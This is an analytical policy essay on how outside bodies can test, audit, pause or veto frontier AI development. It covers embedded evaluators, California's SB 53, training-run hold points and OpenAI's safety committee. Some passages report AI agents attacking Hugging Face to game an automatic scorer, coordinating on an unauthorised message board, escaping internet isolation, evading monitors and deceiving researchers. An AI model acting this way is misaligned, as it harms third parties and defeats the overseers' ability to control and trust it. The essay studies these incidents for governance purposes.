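Testers normally send their findings to the developer, which can fix the fault and decide how much to publish. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. The flaws could have let an attacker take control of that computer. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The UK institute had also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse.

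Advice works best in cases like this, where the flaws were specific, the fix was quick, and OpenAI itself wanted to keep strangers from hijacking its customers' sessions. A three-month launch delay would cost a company much more, and a tester who recommends one has no more power to require it.

### The American request of September 2026

On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already withheld another model, Mythos 5.1. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models.

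That is a reasonable aim, and American testing is better than none. But the British institute could not insist on doing its own testing, because its access turned out to depend on the consent of both the developer and the developer's government.

The White House has since reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). When the Telegraph published its report on 11 October, Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models had been out for nearly three weeks. British testers who started then could still find faults for the companies to fix, but could no longer influence the launch.

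Anthropic appears to have complied with what was formally only a request. Earlier in the year the US government had blocked it from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, so the company had reason to take the request seriously. A testing institute that can only test and advise cannot expect the same response.

Parliament could strengthen the institute by requiring developers to let it test a model before they sell it in Britain. This would give the institute access without a veto, as OpenAI's June proposal would for CAISI. Developers might still launch elsewhere first, and the American government could object.

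### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to hosting "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work in its offices with roughly the same access as an employee. The first team came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company won't publish some evidence about risk because it would help malicious actors or competitors, but outsiders can examine that evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

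The six METR employees have company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into each category. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

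METR has no say over Anthropic's decisions, and Anthropic gave it access voluntarily. Anthropic compares the arrangement with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners work for an agency that can order the bank to change its practices, and the bank cannot remove them.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The essay quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR also acknowledges that developers have given it access and tokens (an allowance for running their models), which it uses for research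 and engineering as well as evaluations.

These objections would be decisive if METR were supposed to block decisions. As an adviser, it has done better than Gyges's argument would suggest, and it has not acted as one would expect a captive reviewer to act. In May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise a public risk report after METR's criticism. In November, METR thought it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

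The redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) are more troubling. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, state that they depended on redacted material and describe much of what was missing. But readers have to trust METR's interpretation of the missing evidence, and even METR and Anthropic's researchers were quite uncertain how to fit the evidence together.

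In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. The redactions in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) hid nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report marks it. Deeper access seems to have given METR more evidence that it could not share.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only mean that the model learned in training to game them. If so, other researchers need to see the evidence to develop better methods, and private verdicts don't help them much.

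Embedded evaluators are voluntary now but may become a legal requirement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes them in its five principles for American legislation, and Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support their funding, access and independence. A law that prevented developers from ending evaluators' access would remove one of Gyges's objections, but the evaluators would still be advisers.

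### What an audit can establish

Testing a model is narrower than auditing the company that makes it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine how a developer protects its models from theft, how its staff use them, and how its managers decide that a model is safe. Auditors would interview staff, read governance records and check how the company allocates computing power. Their findings would expire when the assumptions behind them no longer held, which could happen within days if the developer changed the model or the software around it.

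The proposal grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor has to rely less on the company's own claims.

| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides, and mostly judges a particular system | The best current practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more confidential information, relies less on company statements and assesses risks across the company | The near-term goal for the leading developers |
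| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's access at Anthropic looks closer to the second level than the first. But even a very good audit today cannot rule out that the developer has seriously misled the auditor. A government that made release depend on a clean audit would therefore still rely partly on the developer's honesty.

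Auditors also need someone to check them, as federal officials showed when they registered a fictitious ethics committee. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American body that supervises accounting firms. The new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires large online platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor's fee may not depend on the result, and the auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before or after the audit. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to either set out how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or justify not doing so, which means the recommendations can be only advisory.

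The platform rules would transfer to AI fairly easily, but AI auditors, like platform auditors, would be tempted to focus on procedures because they are easier to check. The Act requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against serious risks, and an auditor can confirm that a complaints form exists much more easily than judge whether a platform has done enough about election disinformation. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, has pointed to another difficulty, EconoTimes reports. Evaluators use inconsistent methods, so their results are hard to compare, and those who test only a model may miss the effect of the software that turns it into an agent.

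Yearly audits also suit platforms better than AI models, because new models can come out between audits. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and was launching GPT-6 models by September. An annual audit could still catch problems that persist from one model to the next, such as poor security or managers who overrule their safety staff.

### California's law and OpenAI

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and bars them from making misleading statements about their compliance. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that companies have much of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. SB 53 does not require developers to hire an outside auditor, but Illinois's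 SB 315 does require an audit.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53 within weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI had classed GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as its first with a "high" cybersecurity risk. The group alleged that under OpenAI's own framework, this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

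OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed this model lacked. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI also admitted it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release.

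The watchdog is right on that point, whatever the framework meant. A developer that writes its own rules and interprets them at launch can resolve every doubt in its own favour, and SB 53 gives it a reason to write vaguely. An overseer with binding review could have asked in January what the sentence meant, with very little trouble for anyone. As of 10 February, California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

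The penalties are also small. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine for one violation is always less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent. A low legal cap weakens a rich company's incentive to take care, much as limited assets do in Shavell's model. Suppose adding a missing safeguard would delay a launch by a month and cost $50 million in sales. Even a guaranteed $1 million fine would not persuade the company to add it, though the embarrassment of breaking a published promise might.

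California also sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face by the company's agents, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported.

### When pressure comes in time

Publicity can change a launch if the bad news comes out beforehand and reaches someone who can make the developer take it seriously. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of the AI they buy, especially for health and defence. But as with Aduhelm, pressure from buyers does little for people who never buy the product.

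A tester's most useful bargaining point may be the right to say publicly that a developer refused it access or gave it too little time. Saying so harms the developer only if people expect a test. While several companies routinely submit their models, one that doesn't has to explain why. But no company looks worse than the others when a government asks all of them to hold back, as in September.

Penalties almost always come too late to affect the model that prompted them, but they can affect the next one if the developer expects to be caught and the penalty is large enough to matter. A ruling on GPT-5.3-Codex might make OpenAI and its competitors write clearer safety promises, but it would not undo anything customers had already done with the model.

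## Training runs and use inside the company

Fines and publicity mostly concern models that customers already use, but a developer may run a model for months before anyone outside can buy it. Testers give an unreleased model difficult tasks, often without the safeguards that customers' versions have. Employees use it to write code, including code for training the next model. A rule that applies only at public release covers none of this, though all of it can harm outsiders. Westover (2026) points out in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that thieves could also steal a company's research ideas and use them to cause harm, even if the company never built a dangerous model itself.

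### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had given them a series of hacking exercises, some of which may be impossible, and a lot of computing time to keep trying. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the attack was led by an internal prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can now use.

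OpenAI asked two METR employees and one from Redwood Research to examine the main week of the attack, and they spent six days working at its premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and that 700 of these agents joined the attack. The agents could already produce answers without properly solving the exercises. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers.

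| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | The activity that led to the attack begins |
| 8 July | The main attack begins |
| 11–13 July | The attack reaches its height |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An OpenAI monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents are responsible |
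| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

The victim announced the attack four days before OpenAI knew it was the source. OpenAI has conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a quicker response.

Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the break-in hurt nobody and did little financial damage. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents, just as badly behaved, could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is a forecast, but the break-in shows that agents will attack strangers to pass a test. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since disclosed dozens of other incidents, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia.

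### What an overseer could know, and when

Before a run starts, an overseer can see the developer's plans and the results from its earlier models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that the developer could submit evidence of the capabilities and risks it expects, details of its information security, and its testing plans. The capability forecast is the least reliable of these. The security arrangements should already exist, so an inspector can check them, as one would inspect a laboratory before an experiment on a dangerous pathogen.

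More evidence becomes available during training. In pretraining, the first stage, the model only absorbs data, and the main danger is that someone steals it. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing well, often with tools for running code or reaching other computers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company considered reinforcement learning runs and internal use its riskiest work because they combine a capable model with access to tools and sensitive systems.

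The July attack had a warning sign of this kind. OpenAI's report on the incident, quoted by Forlini, found that unintended communication among agents "rose sharply over the course of training". An overseer who saw test results every few weeks could have asked about this trend before July. The overseer might still have missed the danger, since OpenAI trains its agents to talk to each other and did not recognise the danger either.

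An overseer can judge a model best at the end of a training run, when testers can examine the finished model for weeks. But by then the model has used tools throughout its training and perhaps helped employees with their work. If the overseer waits until this point to decide, it will be too late to prevent any harm the model has already done.

### Notification, approval, hold points and orders to pause

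A government could require developers only to tell it about a planned run, or it could make them wait for approval. It could also set hold points, where training stops when a model reaches a certain capability and resumes only when the overseer agrees. Or it could let training proceed and keep the power to order a pause. The right-hand column of the table gives the probable effect of each rule on the July break-in.

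| Rule | If the overseer does nothing | Probable effect in July |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Training goes ahead | None, though officials would have known about the run |
| Approval before the start | Training does not begin | Little, unless inspectors had found the weaknesses in the test environment |
| Hold points | Training stops at the next point | Possibly enough, if strong hacking ability had triggered a check of the environment |
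| Power to order a pause | Training goes ahead | None before the alarm, but control over when testing resumed |

Belfield would start by requiring developers to give notice of a training run, then add requirements as risks grow. Developers would next have to submit a risk assessment, perhaps a safety case for the run. Eventually they might need a regulator's approval, as companies do for rocket launches and some biological experiments. Belfield thinks the extra burden would be small, since companies already plan such expensive runs carefully and only a few can afford them. Governments could deny advanced chips to companies that refused to take part.

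*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes an independent American agency that would license training runs, large data centres and applications built on licensed models. To get a training licence, a company would have to present detailed plans for managing risks, including how it would shut down a system that became too dangerous. A board of experts would set the thresholds and could order a model to be shut down. Requiring approval before training and allowing a shutdown later makes sense because the two decisions rest on different evidence.

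Both proposals decide which runs to cover by computing power, measured in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). Belfield admits that capability would be a more direct measure, but developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, while they know the computing power beforehand. ControlAI sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, half of what Belfield estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4. Belfield describes 10^26 as the emerging standard.

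These figures go out of date quickly. Belfield thought a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP possible by 2030, which would be 20,000 times ControlAI's threshold. If nobody raised the threshold, the agency would eventually have to license a great many ordinary models. A more serious problem is that the threshold could miss dangerous models. Developers now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning and from giving models longer to reason, so a model trained with less computing power may be more dangerous than a larger, older one. Belfield explicitly assumes in these proposals that computing power will keep driving progress. A computing threshold is still good enough for deciding who must notify the government, because a mistake there only creates some paperwork, but it is a poor basis for refusing a run.

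Amodei had already supported a power to block releases, and his November 2026 essay would extend it to training and internal use. Companies would assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or using one internally. The government could block either activity if it posed "an unacceptable risk to the public", but only through a well-defined administrative process. Under the hold points Amodei favours, models that reached certain capability thresholds could not proceed without matching improvements in safety and security.

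The scope of this power then depends on how a law defines "unacceptable". Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, expects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that disputed judgments will be unavoidable because the science of assessing these risks is so immature. He supports the power anyway because he trusts the companies even less to weigh public risks against their own benefits. His position is reasonable, but it means the agency would sometimes stop a harmless run without being able to prove its case.

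Westover goes further and objects to relying on such cases at all, because nobody currently knows how to make a convincing argument that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors under heavy pressure to let development continue may accept weak arguments, and the companies would then carry on with official approval. Stopping only at the threshold may also be too late if development cannot slow down as quickly as planned.

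Some of Westover's colleagues would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that independent auditors verify how each company divides its computing power between customers, safety work and research on new capabilities. It roughly estimates that capping the share for capability research at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay the fastest phase of AI-driven progress by a year. Auditors can measure shares of computing power more easily than they can judge whether a model is safe. But a cap slows safe and dangerous projects alike, and companies would have an incentive to describe capability research as something else. Lifland interprets Amodei as preferring thresholds that block training or deployment over caps of this kind.

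### Pauses that nobody ordered

After the July attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it concluded that its upcoming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) calls this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity.

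Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI continued smaller training runs and work on its products. OpenAI also introduced stricter isolation of test environments and closer monitoring, which uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If the monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity. A regulator could make this rule compulsory without judging any model itself. The company would then have to pause when in doubt, and auditors could check its records for whether it had.

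On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and tested the system further. Kahn takes the escape as a sign that the August improvements were insufficient. OpenAI had decided for itself when it was safe to resume, and it was wrong. An outside overseer might have missed the same gap, but it would not have had a model schedule to protect.

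On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists it separately from Anthropic's pause on the general release of new frontier models, which will last until its filters against misuse improve. That pause keeps finished models from the public but does not stop employees from using them, while the training delay affects a model that does not exist yet.

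Lifland's group estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it suspects that its model slightly underestimates the effect. Other research continues in the meantime, and its results will help the delayed run. Postponing one run therefore does little to slow development as a whole, but six weeks may be very useful if an overseer wants the developer to secure its computers before training a model worth stealing.

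### Rivals, secrecy and the cost of stopping

Anthropic can accept a delay only if competitors do not overtake it. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. At worst, the delay would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead. Unlike a voluntary pause, a legal requirement would at least apply equally to every American developer.

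An external veto would not bind developers in China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the US lead over China in computing power, about nine to one, matters more than a few months of research. That lead would shrink if export controls on chips failed, or if China pooled its chips while American companies did not. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China. The disagreement matters less for a two-week pause to repair a faulty test environment, which would reduce any lead only slightly.

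Developers also have reason to keep their training plans secret, since a description of a run may show competitors which research ideas worked. Regulators can limit this risk by asking for different details at each stage. Belfield suggests that auditors of the largest data centres could detect undeclared runs using anonymised usage reports, which would show whether chips are busy but not what they are calculating. An overseer deciding whether to stop a run would need far more information and secure systems of its own.

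Stopping a run can leave very expensive chips idle, but developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they can resume later without losing their work. They can also move some of the chips to other tasks, as OpenAI did. The cost still grows each week, so any order to pause should state what the developer must fix and when the overseer will look again. A pause does not always lower a developer's share price. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the training delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), though a single day's trading could reflect many other things.

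### Starting a run

Under the four tests, the case for a veto over starting a training run is weak. The decision is easy to undo because the developer can stop the run the next day. An overseer has little evidence about what the model will be able to do, and another company may soon train a similar one. Outsiders would bear much of any later harm, but refusing permission at this stage is a blunt way to prevent it.

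Notification is useful because it helps overseers decide where to look. Binding review can cover what they can judge in advance, which is mainly whether the company can protect the model's weights from theft and keep its agents off the internet. If the security is inadequate, the overseer can order specific improvements before the run starts, without having to predict how intelligent the model will be.

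### Continuing a run

The case for a veto is stronger once a model has tools. The developer can pause training, but it cannot undo an attack on someone else's computers or recover leaked private images, and outsiders suffer that harm. By then, the overseer also has test results and monitoring records to judge. Competition weakens the case for a veto less here than at release. If officials block the sale of one company's model, criminals may use a rival's. But stopping one company's agents from escaping prevents that escape, even if a rival's training run later causes another.

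An overseer adds more when the developer is slow to notice trouble. With the invented figures from the earlier formula, and assuming that a pause prevents all the remaining harm, a veto over continuing does better than later correction if correction would prevent less than about 75 percent of the harm. A wrongful pause loses less than a permanent refusal. If the loss is 5 units instead of 20, the threshold rises to about 88 percent. OpenAI took a week to discover what its agents had done, so later correction was evidently not working well in July. Monitoring that stopped agents within an hour would remove much of the need for an outside veto.

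The best point for a veto may be the decision to resume a run after a serious incident. By then everyone knows what went wrong, the run has stopped, and an overseer can ask the fairly narrow question of whether the repair works. A stop power with a short deadline would suit this decision, because a developer that had fixed the fault would not have to wait indefinitely for a busy agency. Hold points at set capability levels make sense for the same reason, provided each one triggers a check of particular safeguards. Westover's objection would apply if overseers had to judge at a hold point whether the model is safe in general.

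### Use inside the company

Most internal use does not need approval. If an employee asks a new model to tidy a spreadsheet or write a routine program, the company can check the result and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. An overseer could audit the records later. Agents that work for long periods with access to sensitive systems are closer to the July case, so the same hold points should cover them.

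Using a model to build its successor is harder to undo. A flaw in the first model, or deliberate sabotage by it, could carry over into the second before anyone noticed. Amodei worries that AI's role in AI research could grow faster than people's ability to control it, and METR's November findings at Anthropic suggest that AI is already speeding up the work. Amodei proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and that a qualified agency be able to extend the wait. In the meantime, Anthropic will try a 14-day wait, during which employees may still use the model for safety and security work.

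Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short, because even over six more generations of models the waits would add up to only twelve weeks. Lifland is more positive, and estimates that the 14-day rule would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks if developers followed it throughout, and that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would ideally combine waiting periods with a cap on research computing, because the cap slows progress immediately and the waits have more effect in the long run.

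A wait is also only as useful as what testers learn from it. Three investigators took six days on site to examine a single incident that everyone already knew about. In two weeks, embedded evaluators could check a new model for a few known kinds of bad behaviour, but they could hardly establish that it would not sabotage research. A 60-day wait looks more useful if evaluators have full access from the first day, but not very useful if they spend half of it negotiating for access.

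The boundary is also difficult to draw. Amodei notes that AI companies have used models for years to filter data and speed up calculations, and banning all of that would stop ordinary programming. IFP, a think tank, would instead specify which kinds of automated research are dangerous and, once a company passed a threshold, give it incentives to move resources into safety or new applications. Incentives may be enough for gradual shifts, but they would do little to stop a company determined to let a new model redesign its successor this month. A temporary ban on that use is therefore easier to justify than a veto over all internal deployment. The ban would have to apply to every frontier developer the government can reach, since otherwise the most cautious company would lose ground.

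## Vetoes already used on AI releases

Two outside bodies have already held up releases of frontier models. The chair of a committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested two delays. A US Commerce Department order of 12 June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for every customer, three days after launching one of them.

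### A committee with the power to halt releases

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee in 2024 to make recommendations. Its first members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, according to OpenAI (2024). That September, Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. It also gained the power to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's safety concerns, Engadget reported.

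A year later, OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and OpenAI's nonprofit exists to benefit all of humanity. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists what OpenAI promised in return for her not objecting:

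- The committee stays in the nonprofit, which appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- It can require safety measures, and can halt a release even if the model meets the risk thresholds that would otherwise permit it.
- Its chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend the company's board meetings and see what its directors see.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not the interests of shareholders.

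The second promise gives the committee wide discretion. OpenAI normally uses its own Preparedness Framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, to decide whether a model is safe to release. The committee could refuse a release without showing that the company broke this framework, for example because it thinks the framework is too lax.

Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). But they also make OpenAI accountable to public officials for these promises and require it to warn Delaware before significantly changing its governance.

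It is less clear which form of veto the committee holds. A power to halt releases sounds like a stop power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a September report by members of the advocacy groups Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, describes a contractual right of approval, which would be an approval requirement. OpenAI hasn't published the contract. In his testimony, Kolter mentioned a "final review" of models, which suggests releases normally wait for the committee.

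### Two formal delays

In November 2025 Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever held up a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Six months later, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said its questions or requests for more data had caused delays on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back.

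This is good evidence that the power exists in practice. But Kolter did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. The company may have accepted the delays because it respects the committee, or because they were short and cost it little. The informal delays may have mattered more than the formal ones, since a committee that has to finish its review before a launch can slow the launch just by asking a question.

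GPT-6 Astra was a harder case. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that it was the company's first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI argued that its safeguards were good enough. For instance, in tests where people tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

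OpenAI released Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, reported that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating information in its chain of thought, and could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. Astra also broke fewer safety restrictions than its predecessor, so a careful committee could have approved the release on this evidence, but it could equally have asked for another month to improve the monitors.

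The committee has the final say on releases such as Astra, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026). But neither of OpenAI's two documents mentions the committee, so outsiders can't tell whether it set conditions or simply agreed. TechCrunch asked what Kolter thought of OpenAI's approach to safety after the summer's incidents, and OpenAI did not reply.

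Later that month OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI's managers may have decided this without pressure from the committee.

### Shared directors and missing staff

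When Not For Private Gain published its report, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board. The two newest directors had joined both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant customer of OpenAI. Directors who sit on both boards would be deciding whether to delay a product that the company's board wants to sell.

OpenAI had promised to have a second director who served only the nonprofit by late October 2026. On 9 September, Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, joined the committee and the board of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation says he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so his appointment seems to keep the promise.

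Christiano is unlikely to simply defer to OpenAI as a committee member. Christiano (2026) writes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also advises CAISI, the government testing centre, but will now stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations there, so the government can no longer use his expertise for testing.

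All the committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have staff to help oversee the company. The nonprofit had made several hires for its charitable grants but had not appointed a chief executive. Asked in court whether it employed anyone for AI safety research, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The question was about research, but a committee without staff would also have to rely on the company to tell it about any problems. These few part-time directors also have a lot of work to do, since OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

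The lack of staff is probably a worse weakness than the shared directors. Directors with divided loyalties may hesitate to refuse a dangerous release, but a committee with nobody to examine the evidence may not recognise that a release is dangerous.

OpenAI has not explained what it counts as a "safety and security" decision either, so the committee's authority over training runs or military contracts is uncertain. It could do so in the yearly report on its mission that it promised the attorneys general. The first report was due about a year after the October 2025 agreement and had not appeared by early September 2026. The critics want the report to cover when the committee has used its powers, what resources it has, and whether its contractual rights would still hold if the company sold shares to the public.

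### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable is the public version, while Mythos has some safeguards removed and is available only to selected users.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on voluntary testing of new models |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
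| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the department's letter |
| 23 June | A company called Legion Legaltech challenges the order in court |
| 26 June | The government lets more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department lifts the order |
| 1 July | Anthropic starts to restore access |

The order covered foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Anthropic switched off both models for all customers instead of sorting them by nationality. Older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. The law firm describes the order as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

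According to Anthropic, officials were worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable's use for hacking tasks, such as finding software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

The department gave no warning of its letter, which was secret until Bloomberg published it. But Anthropic probably knew officials were unhappy. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the administration had asked the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that Amodei had resisted.

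Anthropic got the restriction on two of its models lifted by making promises to the government. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) describes a letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, lists them. Anthropic would look for and address security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on protocols for these and future models. An order about two models therefore gave officials some influence over future ones as well. The Commerce Department also reserved the right to reimpose the restriction if Anthropic broke its promises or "should circumstances change".

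Anthropic added a safeguard against the technique that had apparently worried officials. A source at the company told Reuters that the software flaws found with the technique were already known and patched.

### Whether using a model is an export

The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds two main problems with this.

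The rule the department cited covers military intelligence users from a list of countries, including China and Russia. The order applied to foreigners of every nationality, and officials did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would serve.

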